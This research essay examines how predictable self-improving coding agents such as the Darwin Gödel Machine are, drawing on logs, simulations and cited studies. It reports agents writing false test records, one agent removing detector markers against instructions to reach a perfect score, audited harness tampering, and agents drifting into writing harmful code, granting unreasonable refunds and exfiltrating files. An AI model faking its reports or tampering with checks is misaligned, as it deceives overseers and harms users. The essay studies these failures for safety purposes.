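Two further studies from 2026 compare archive systems only with each other. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent study how agents from other lineages handled the same task before it edits itself. With 200 test attempts and 24 new agents for each method, their system scored 93.2% on Polyglot tasks, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Without the comparison across lineages, it scored 74.6%. An archive can therefore supply information as well as parents, and a hill-climber could also use one for information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, so their results give little evidence of how much scores vary between runs.

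*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the score of every agent in repeated runs of two archive systems, GEA and PCE. GEA lets pairs of parents share their experience. PCE chooses parents in the same way but also gives them a summary of how the whole population has performed. The table shows the best score out of 60 in the first ten generations of each run.

| System | SWE-bench runs | Polyglot runs |
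|---|---|---|
| GEA | 43, 41 | 54, 51, 49 |
| PCE | 45, 45 | 60, 59, 60 |

In the two GEA runs on SWE-bench, the best first-generation agent solved 41 tasks in one run and 25 in the other. By the end of the tenth generation, the gap had shrunk from 16 tasks to two. The run that started badly caught up, as the less fit populations did in the biological experiments. From the first generation alone, it would have been reasonable but wrong to expect very different final scores.

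The GEA runs on Polyglot varied more in when they found their best agent. One found it in the fourth generation and another in the ninth. Yan and colleagues extended the third run to twenty generations, and it found its best agent in the fourteenth. Its best score was 49 after ten generations and 55 after twenty, so forecasting the final score also requires knowing when the run will stop.

PCE's scores vary less than GEA's, but on Polyglot two of its three runs solved every task, and scores near the maximum hide differences between runs, just as scores at zero do. The two identical SWE-bench scores are also weak evidence of consistency. When Yan and colleagues tested one of those two agents five more times, it solved 39, 43, 45, 44 and 40 tasks. Since the same agent's score varied by as much as six tasks, two runs with equal scores could have produced agents of quite different quality.

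Some systems change their rule for choosing parents during a run, so an observer would have to predict the next rule as well as the next parent. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that does this. On a programming-contest problem, a rule that favoured the best untried agent sent five of seven attempts to the same parent, and none of them improved on it. The agent then spread its attempts more widely. On another task it narrowed its search, dropping a bonus for unusual candidates and giving the leader 2.5 times the normal weight, because only the leader's lineage was still improving.

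Testing whether archives make scores less repeatable than hill-climbing would take more runs than any of these studies made. If scores follow a bell curve and one method's standard deviation is twice the other's, researchers would need about 18 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For the full Darwin Gödel Machine, 18 SWE-bench runs would have cost almost $400,000 at the 2025 price of $22,000 each. The shorter runs that Ren and colleagues made with a cheap model cost about $45 each. If hill-climbing runs cost the same, all 36 runs would cost about $1,600.

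## What the records of completed runs show

Researchers can also study predictability by asking what somebody could have foreseen at each step of a finished run. This costs far less than repeating the run, and it covers single modifications as well as final scores. Zhang and colleagues released logs from six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, covering the full system, the version with a fixed editor and the latest-only version, each on SWE-bench and Polyglot. The researcher He used these logs to find out whether the failure that prompts an edit influences what the edit repairs.

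### Whether edits repair the failures that prompt them

When the machine works from a failed task, it picks that task, the target, at random from the parent's failures. If the target doesn't influence the edit, the child should be no more likely to solve it than any other task the parent failed. For example, if a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves five of them, the target would have a 12.5% chance of being among the five. Adding up these chances over all the modifications gives the number of targets that the children should repair by luck. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus, or whether the virus only selects mutants that arise anyway.

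In 145 modifications, the child worked and attempted its target. Twelve of these children solved it, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The children solved 8.3% of their targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test could have missed a small benefit, but it had an 89% chance of detecting a benefit of 8 points. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 children solved its target.

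An edit can still be useful if it helps its target task no more than the others, for example by removing a fault that causes every failure. The machine's proposals were also meant to be general. He looked for a broader effect, in which a failure in one programming language or repository leads to repairs of other tasks in the same group, but did not detect one.

Knowing the target also helped little in predicting the proposal. In the main SWE-bench run, a proposal's text was closer to its own target than to another of the parent's failures 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no connection.

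Goals that the designers wrote in advance gave a better idea of what a successful edit would do. The machine made 25 attempts with the goal of avoiding empty patches. Eight produced a working agent that attempted at least 50 tasks, and all eight submitted a smaller share of empty patches than their parents. The goal about very long inputs led to six such agents in 34 attempts, and all six hit the length limit less often than their parents. But when He also counted the failed attempts, neither goal clearly raised the chance of getting an agent with the intended improvement. Edits with a designer's goal raised the score about as much as other edits, by an average of 0.34 points compared with 0.33.

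### How the best score rises when the average edit does little

In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit broke almost as many tasks as it repaired. Children scored an average of 1.1 points higher than their parents on the tasks both attempted, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. With only 39 children, a gain this small could easily be due to chance. The best score in the run still rose from 20% to 50%.

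Selection can produce such a rise even when edits don't change the score on average. Suppose that every edit either adds 6 points to an agent's score or subtracts 6, with equal probability, and that the tests measure scores exactly. A search that starts at 20 and always continues from the best agent keeps the gains and drops the losses, so it reaches 50 on average after ten edits. It finishes between 38 and 62 about 89% of the time. However, all 1,024 sequences of gains and losses are equally likely, so nobody could say in advance which edits will help. Latest-only search keeps the losses as well, so its latest agent still scores 20 on average after ten edits.

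This example uses hill-climbing, so a fairly predictable score with an unpredictable path does not require an archive.

He simulated the actual SWE-bench runs in a similar way. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, and He took the spread of their effects, the noise in the tests and the share of working agents from the logs. The simulation used the machine's own rules for choosing parents. The table compares the highest score in each real run with the highest scores in 2,000 simulated runs.

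| Version | Real run | Simulated median | Simulated 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| Fixed editor | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Latest-only search | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

The simulations show that selection among undirected edits would be enough to produce the real scores, but not that it did. He calls them a sufficiency check because their settings come from the same runs they are meant to match.

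The range in the table is 28 points wide with an archive and 4 points wide without one, but this difference does not show that an archive makes the score less predictable. Latest-only search does not select on score, so its narrow range is not evidence about hill-climbing, which does. The narrow range also follows from his assumption that all the variation in the latest-only run was noise in the tests, which means the simulated edits in that version have no effect. Its highest score is therefore the luckiest result from repeatedly testing an unchanged agent. If an agent with a true score of 0.20 is tested about 26 times with the same noise, its highest result falls between 0.23 and 0.27 nine times out of ten.

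A simulated hill-climber would have been a better comparison. It would probably have improved too, because it would have selected from the same varied edits.

The wide range for the full system may also overstate how much real runs differ. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the three real runs on Polyglot. If real runs varied as much as the simulated ones, three of them would have scores this close together only about 7% of the time. The two figures may differ because they come from different benchmarks. Real runs may also keep finding the same few improvements, which would bring their scores closer together than independent random edits would.

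Editing themselves seems to have helped agents keep producing children that worked, although better agents' edits did not raise the score more. In the main SWE-bench run, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. When the first agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it had to edit looked less and less like its own.

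### Tests in which feedback did direct the edits

Other systems may show more direction than these logs do. In a controlled experiment by He, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of written instructions. The model then saw one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and revised the instructions. Of 27 working revisions, 14 corrected the answer to that question, about twice the 7.6 expected by chance.

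These revisions nevertheless lowered the total score by 19 points on average. Many rewrote a line about answer length and format, and more than half of the newly broken answers were too long, in the wrong format or missing the final answer line. An observer could have predicted fairly well which question a revision would fix and still been wrong to expect a higher total score.

Results were better when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten. The revisions fixed 61% of the questions shown and 24% of the other failures, and raised the score by an average of 5.4 points. A single faulty rule caused many failures, so correcting it could fix many questions at once.

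A second experiment kept the target the same and changed only which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

He cannot say which difference between the experiments and the Darwin Gödel Machine explains the contrast. For example, the small models were shown the failure itself, while the machine's editing agent was shown only another model's proposal. The logs also come from one system that used one pair of models for diagnosis and editing. They record only one evaluation of each agent, and most of the Polyglot child agents attempted only ten tasks.

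### Whether an agent's score predicts its descendants

Searches that prefer high-scoring parents are based on the assumption that a good score is a sign of good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using finished runs of three systems. They measured how closely different predictors correlated with the highest score reached by any of an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The main figures give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more test results, and the figures in brackets weight all agents equally.

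| System | Predictor | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own score | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.383 (0.357) |
| Robeyns and colleagues' greedy system | the agent's own score | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.274 (0.274) |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | results of the agent's clade | 0.778 (0.512) | 0.626 (0.873) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line forecast would account for. For an agent's own score, this share is between 8% and 20%, so the score helps a little but leaves most of the differences between lineages unexplained. The figures are about as low for the greedy system as for the archive system, so scores are no better for recognising promising ancestors in the greedy system.

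The alternative predictor uses a clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 30 and 27. Agent Y solves 24, and its two children solve 18 each. Y scores higher on its own, 40% against 20%, but X has the higher clade score, 38% against 33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose X as the next parent.

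The clade score has an advantage in this comparison because it uses results from an agent's descendants. A newly created agent has no descendants, so the score adds no information beyond that agent's own test results. Wang and colleagues removed the most direct overlap by excluding the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The correlation therefore measures how well an agent's other branches predict its best one, which is useful during a search but not before it.

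High-scoring agents become parents more often, which gives them more chances to have an excellent descendant. This alone would create some correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score, so even the low figures in the table may overstate how well a score predicts an agent's potential.

Records from other searches also show that the current leader often does not lead to the best later result. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for better algorithms for training language models that selects three parents each round. The parent with the highest score produced the strongest descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with seven expected by chance. The system in *AgentGA* develops several lines of solutions in parallel. In 8 of its 14 longer runs, the line that finished best was not in the lead halfway through.

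### What changes during a run

Scores do not show what kind of change produced them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems. These systems improve a program for a given task and do not modify themselves, so the findings apply to self-improving agents only by analogy. But like self-improving agents, the systems use a language model to edit code and tests to select among the edited versions.

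The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a higher score were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an external software library, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a central part of the algorithm. A forecast that the next edit will adjust numerical settings would often be right, but it would miss many of the edits most likely to raise the score.

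The runs also repeated earlier work. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations before. Most of the 100 iterations in each run did not lead to the final best program, which was typically only four edits away from the starting program on contest problems and six on mathematical ones.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested the difference between path and score directly by repeating individual steps. For each of 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never copies of the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score. Repeating a step therefore led to different code with a somewhat similar score, but did not reliably reproduce the full breakthrough.

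On the mathematical problems, much of the late progress seems to have come from better numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only these settings, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. One could therefore roughly estimate a run's final score at its halfway point without knowing any of the later edits. The estimate would sometimes be far off, as in one case where the adjusted program scored 0.886 but the full run had reached only 0.521.

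A forecast that predicts the score accurately may still mispredict performance on new tests. For the contest problems, the researchers re-scored 30 runs on private tests that the search had not used. In nine runs, the private result got worse while the public score improved.

### Forecasts made before an edit is tested

Some recent systems try to predict the effect of an edit before they spend money on testing it, and the accuracy of these predictions directly measures how foreseeable single steps are. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) fitted a simple formula to 96 edits of a coding agent's scaffold, using the parent's score and eight numbers summarising each edit's text. On edits left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.34. That is better than guessing, but the formula would often rank a worse edit above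 a better one.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a program that forecasts the result on each task to the archive-based Hyperagents system, which rewrites the forecaster as results come in. On Polyglot, the rewritten forecaster made smaller errors than the version then in use in 19 of 28 comparisons on later edits. This suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from having few results from a particular run and shrinks as the record grows.

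Experience does not help automatically, though. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied logs of a hill-climbing agent that improves machine-learning code, keeping a change only if the result gets better. They showed a language model pairs of proposed changes to the same code, one that had helped and one that had not. When the model gave a consistent answer, it picked the right change 79.5% of the time. On a slightly larger set of pairs, its accuracy was 82.8% at the start of a run but only 56.9% once the agent had accepted three or more changes. Showing the model the outcomes of a few similar past attempts raised the later figure to 83.5%.

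Useful changes also fell from 70% of attempts in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards. This happened without an archive, so later edits can become harder to judge simply because the code has changed and the easy improvements are gone.

The records support forecasts about a whole run better than forecasts about its parts. If the Darwin Gödel Machine were run again on SWE-bench with the same models, one could reasonably expect about half of the attempts to fail and the best score to end well above 20%. The simulated range of 37% to 65% would be a cautious forecast for that score. The better of two proposed edits can be picked with moderate success, but using early scores to pick the ancestor of the eventual winner is not much better than guessing.

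## Reported cases of unforeseen behaviour

Most of the evidence about how self-improving agents behave, as opposed to how they score, comes from incidents that researchers happened to notice and write up. In each case, if a hill-climbing search on the same score would have found the same behaviour, the archive was not necessary to produce it.

### Records of tests that never ran

Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote false records of tests. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent's output listed a test command, six passed tests and a running time of 0.001 seconds, and then explained why the tests had run so fast. The agent had not used any tool, and the model had written the whole record as ordinary text.

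An agent's log becomes part of the model's later input, so a false record can mislead the agent that wrote it. According to Sakana AI, one agent misled in this way later acted as if its changes had passed all the tests.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the frozen model. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to make up tool use when its input was very long and included all the earlier tool calls and results. Instead of making another call, it wrote out a call and result in the same style. A hill-climber using this model could have run into the same problem, as could a programmer who built a scaffold by hand and let the log grow. The search could still make the problem more common by favouring agents with longer logs, but a hill-climber would favour them too if they scored higher.

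### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues then set the machine to reduce these false records. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that made up tool use on one task would probably do so on others. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, so if the model wrote those markers itself, it was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned one point for avoiding such imitations. If it earned that point, it could earn a second by using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, up to 2.0.

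The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score, without objective hacking. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made imitations easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a made-up call from the text when no tool had run. If each task gives a whole number of points, 1.67 is the average of 2, 2 and 1, one point short of perfect.

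Agent 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second changed the log format and removed the markers that the detector needed to recognise made-up tool use, although the instructions said to leave them alone. The underlying problem remained. Zhang and colleagues found the removal in the recorded code change that produced the agent. Sakana AI writes that the machine removed the markers "in some cases" and offered real remedies in many others.

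The two agents show how hard it is to tell a remedy from a hack by its score. Deleting a made-up call and removing the markers both keep the detector from catching the call, but only deletion keeps the false record from misleading the model later.

Zhang and colleagues attribute agent 114's behaviour to the general tendency of a measure to become unreliable once a system optimises it, not to the archive. They had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they report, without giving figures, that hacking was more frequent when these functions were visible. This fits their explanation, since an agent that can read a test can more easily find an edit that passes it. Reading the test would help a hill-climber, which keeps no archive, just as much.

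A hill-climber might well have found the same hack. Suppose every edit has a 1% chance of removing the markers and producing a perfect score. There would then be a 78% chance that at least one of 150 edits does this, whichever agents the search edits. A hill-climber would adopt the hacked agent immediately, and no later agent could score higher.

The archive affected how this run reached the hack, although the hack counted as a success because of the score. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, agent 96 already existed when the machine made agent 114. A hill-climber would by then have been editing agent 96, but the machine went back to an agent only one modification away from the first. Zhang and colleagues report no hill-climbing run on this score that could confirm this explanation.

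### An audit of whole runs

A few incidents do not show how often agents make such edits. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the changes in published runs of several systems for "harness tampering". They define this as a change to the scaffold that breaks an obligation about how versions run or how the system measures, selects, records or passes them on. A change can count as tampering regardless of what the model intended or whether the score rose.

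| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ADAS keeps an archive of agent designs, and AFlow searches a tree of possible workflows. The systems with the highest and lowest rates in the table can therefore both draw on earlier versions, which suggests that other features matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues left out baseline and ablation runs, so they have no figures for the greedy or latest-only versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

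The rates also depend on how reliable the auditor is. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor, Luna, by planting tampering and harmless edits in real code changes. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the errors are independent. The harmless edits closely matched the tampering in location and apparent purpose, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

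Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This does not necessarily contradict the audit, because its definition of tampering does not require malice and includes, for example, leaving a required item out of a record. Of the audit's findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned record-keeping.

Some findings persisted from the first ten iterations to the final best agents, which carried an average of 3.5 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. A hill-climber would also pass such flaws on to later versions.

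### Surprises from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had seen similar behaviour long before language models could edit code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of it.

One case concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, candidates were scored on how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that candidate and to the others. Like agent 114, the candidate had removed something the test relied on. The search had a fixed objective, and a hill-climber would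 have accepted the same change.

Another case came from a project that used MAP-Elites, which searches for variety, to build a repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot. The algorithm grouped gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground and looked for the fastest gait in each group. It found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, though the researchers had thought it impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground.

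Selecting for variety mattered here, although MAP-Elites is not pure novelty search. A hill-climber rewarded only for speed would not have kept a slower gait just because it was unusual. It might have found elbow-walking if the researchers had set it to find the fastest gait that didn't use the feet, but they had no reason to search for something they thought impossible.

In two robot-arm experiments, different kinds of search found unexpected ways around a disabled part. In one, MAP-Elites searched for ways to move a small box to as many places as possible. The researchers had disabled the gripper, but the search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open, so that it held the box firmly. In the other, from 1996, the fixed objective was to reach a point in mid-air, and a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm learned to swing its elbow so that inertia turned the whole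 robot towards the target. Such workarounds can therefore arise even with a fixed objective.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers mean to select for and what they actually select for.

### Drift without an archive

Agents can also develop unsafe habits without any search over stored versions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that wrote down strategies from its past work and used them on later tasks. Before it had this memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of practice on ordinary programming tasks from SWE-bench, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

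Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. This suggests that the agent's reliance on past experience was part of the problem, but the instruction did not restore its original behaviour.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first but became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The first 50 rounds gave little reason to expect this.

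The case involved a score but no archive. A hill-climber that kept the highest-rated version could have learned the same behaviour, because customers' ratings did not reflect the cost to the company.

Shao and colleagues also report a fall in refusals, from 36.3% to 5.6%, after AFlow optimised a coding workflow. This happened even with an archive, since AFlow's tree search can return to earlier versions. The change looked harmless because the best workflow made three attempts at a task and combined the results. On harmful requests, however, the final step sometimes favoured the more detailed answer, which could also be more dangerous. A hill-climber could easily have found this workflow, since making several attempts is a common way to improve coding scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced agents that make several attempts and choose the best.

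Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks the agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, the agent receives a request for only the standard scripts and sends out private files again.

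In the experiment, each of 21 combinations of agent and learning method went through a series of malicious and harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, and each update built on the existing library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

The malicious tasks caused most of the harm in the new session. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This experiment is therefore evidence about agents that learn from bad examples, whereas the coding agent became less safe after ordinary work.

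Selecting for usefulness would not have solved the problem. Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more likely to carry out malicious ones in 17, so in at least 11 combinations the agents became both more useful and more dangerous. A hill-climber that selected only for usefulness would have accepted all of these changes as improvements.

These studies show that agents can drift into unsafe behaviour without an archive. Neither study compared the same agent with and without one, so their results do not establish whether adding an archive would make the drift more or less common.

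### What anecdotes cannot show

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for stories and selected from 90 submissions. People don't submit stories about runs in which nothing unusual happened, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common surprises are.

This makes it impossible to compare search methods by counting stories. Suppose that 1,000 runs with a fixed objective produced 20 surprises, and 100 runs with an archive produced five. A collection of all 25 stories would contain four times as many from fixed-objective runs, even though only 2% of those runs produced a surprise, compared with 5% of archive runs.

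Many surprises go unreported because, according to Lehman and colleagues, researchers often treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and publish only the final experiment. These omissions could therefore make surprises look either more or less common than they are.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what a hill-climber would have found. Lehman and colleagues warn that a surprising result can look obvious once someone has explained it. Reading about an agent that removed the markers makes it easy to see that doing so would raise the score, but it does not tell us how likely a hill-climber was to try it.

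*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a newly discovered failure may already have existed in earlier versions that nobody had tested for it. If a later agent writes a false test record, researchers should therefore give its ancestors equally long logs before concluding that a recent modification caused the problem.

The experiment on false test records would be a good way to compare the two kinds of search directly, because each agent attempts only three tasks. At the main experiment's rate of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing 150 agents would cost about $2,600, plus the cost of the edits. Researchers could run the archive rule and a hill-climber several times each and count how many runs produce an agent that removes the markers.

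## What can be bounded by holding parts of the system fixed

Nobody can list in advance the agents an archive search will produce, but designers can decide which parts of the system those agents may change. The table shows six fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and what each one limits.

| Fixed part | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | the probability of each response to a given input | which inputs the scaffold sends, and what it does with the responses |
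| Evaluator | what counts as a high score | how agents reach that score, and how they behave elsewhere |
| Rule for choosing parents | each agent's chance of being the next parent | what the parent will change |
| Test for entering the archive | which agents the search can build on | what else those agents can do |
| Sandbox | what agents can affect while they run inside it | what they become, and what they do outside it |
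| Time limit | how long each execution lasts | how much an agent does in that time |

### Limits on effects

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent and every self-modification inside one, with limited network access and a strict time limit. If the sandbox works, an agent inside it cannot delete files on the host computer, however its code has changed. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because nobody has to determine what the code would do.

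But a sandbox limits an agent's effects without limiting the agent itself. If an agent acquired a habit of deleting files it considers unnecessary, the sandbox would contain the damage only until somebody ran the agent elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the agents they found to real development environments.

A coding agent's sandbox also needs some openings. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents no general internet access, but the agents could install Linux and Python packages from a local copy of the usual repositories, and they had to reach the language model. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a bound has to check what can pass through each opening.

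A time limit for each execution and a cap on iterations together bound the length of a run. They limit the amount of searching less tightly, since an evolved agent may call the model more often than its ancestors did. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could run a small evolutionary search within a single iteration, so 100 iterations may involve far more than 100 candidate versions.

### Fixed tests and a fixed search rule

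A fixed evaluator lets people compare agents from the beginning and end of a run on the same scale. Agents also can't raise their scores by editing the scoring program, though they may be able to edit something it relies on, as agent 114 did when it removed the markers. In *Hyperagents*, the agents never see the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues say this prevents direct leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score.

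Under the fixed rule for choosing parents, an agent can influence its chance of selection only through its score and its number of working children. The test for entering the archive requires each agent to run and edit code, which guarantees a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. An agent that edits code well and also deletes its logs would pass.

### The frozen model

Freezing a model's weights fixes how likely it is to give each response to a particular input, but an agent's success also depends on its scaffold. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on 20% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes five independent attempts and can recognise a correct one will succeed 67% of the time with the same weights.

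Zhang and colleagues write that the underlying model inherently limits the Darwin Gödel Machine. This must be true at some level, but scores measured before the search are a poor guide to that limit. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, from 50.8% to over 93% by changing only the scaffold.

The limit can also change when people put a different model into the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested their first agent and their best SWE-bench agent with two models that the search had not used. The table compares the results with those for the original model.

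| Model | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, so predicting an improvement would have been right. The size of the improvement was much harder to predict. The first agent scored about the same with each model, yet the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times the gain with o3-mini. Each new score comes from 200 tasks, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with o3-mini.

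A measurement therefore applies to a particular scaffold with a particular model. Suppose a company requires an extra security review for any agent that scores above 55%. The evolved agent would be exempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but would need the review with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though its code would be the same.

Other scaffolds also transfer well. The one that Liu and colleagues evolved with Qwen scored 96.9% on Polyglot when they ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. When run with Qwen, the scaffold that ELITE had evolved with DeepSeek outperformed the two archive systems' transferred scaffolds on all three benchmarks. Such transfer is useful for upgrading an agent, but it means a safety limit measured with a weak model may fail once someone installs a stronger one.

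### Reviewing and undoing changes

Zhang and colleagues list among their safeguards the archive's record of changes and the ability to go back to an earlier version. They also warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand, in which case a complete record would be less useful.

An agent with an unsafe change may already have descendants by the time somebody finds the change. Suppose, for simplicity, that every agent in the archive has the same chance of being the next parent. Then in an archive of n agents, the i-th agent added has n/i − 1 descendants on average, so the 10th agent in an archive of 40 has an average of three. These descendants may be on different branches, and reviewers have to check each one because a later edit may have removed the unsafe change or built on it. If the change raises the agent's score, the agent will probably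 have more descendants than this.

In a hill-climber, the unsafe change would be easier to trace but could affect more of the search. If the hill-climber adopts agent 10, all 30 later agents descend from it. Undoing the change then means repairing the current agent or discarding every agent after agent 9. In the archive, about 36 of the 40 agents would not descend from agent 10, and the search could continue from them.

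However, descent doesn't capture every influence. When an agent in Liu and colleagues' system borrows a method from another lineage, the archive attaches the child to only one of the two lineages. An unsafe method could therefore spread to a branch where no ancestor had it, so reviewers would need a record of every run that each edit drew on.

Gong and colleagues propose ways to measure how risks spread. They would assess single versions, accepted updates, sequences of updates and whole lineages. For an update, they compare the new version with the old one under the same evaluator and in the same environment:

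change in risk = risk of the new version − risk of the old version

Gong and colleagues would map how each version in a lineage derives from others, including through reused data or skills. They would then report how many descendants an unsafe change affects (reach), how many steps down the lineage it extends (depth) and how long it takes to appear (delay). Suppose agent 12 deletes its logs, and so do its child, agent 18, and 18's child, agent 22. Another child of agent 12 does not, and nobody has tested a fifth agent in the lineage. The reach is two so far and the depth is two. They would list the untested agent separately, since counting it as safe could make the spread look smaller than it is.

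They also propose a measure of whether selection favours risky candidates:

selection-induced risk shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. The measure concerns which updates a system accepts, but one can apply the same calculation to the choice of parents. Suppose an agent that scores 50% deletes its logs on 30% of tasks, while one that scores 40% does so on 10%. Their average risk is 20%. A hill-climber always picks the first, which raises the risk by 10 percentage points. If neither has children, the archive rule picks the first 65% of the time, which raises the risk by only 3 points. If the two risks were swapped, selection would lower the risk by 10 and 3 points instead, so the archive rule weakens the effect of selection whether it raises or lowers risk.

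Removing the original unsafe agent does not show that a repair has worked. Gong and colleagues suggest removing the source of the risk and testing whether the risk remains, then making the repair and letting the system keep adapting to see whether the risk returns. These proposed experiments require a test for the harm in question.

### Releasing the improvement procedure

*Hyperagents* makes more of the system editable. Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and also the procedure that proposes further changes. The evaluator, the tasks, the foundation model and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent gaming and to make runs comparable.

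An editable improvement procedure makes it harder to bound how fast agents can improve. Zhang and colleagues measured how much different procedures could raise an agent's score at grading olympiad mathematics in 50 iterations. The first agent's procedure produced a median gain of 0.0. Procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced a median gain of 0.630 when combined with the task-solving code from those runs, and 0.620 without it. The first agent scored zero because it did not follow the required answer format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. Even so, a forecast based on the first procedure would have been far too low.

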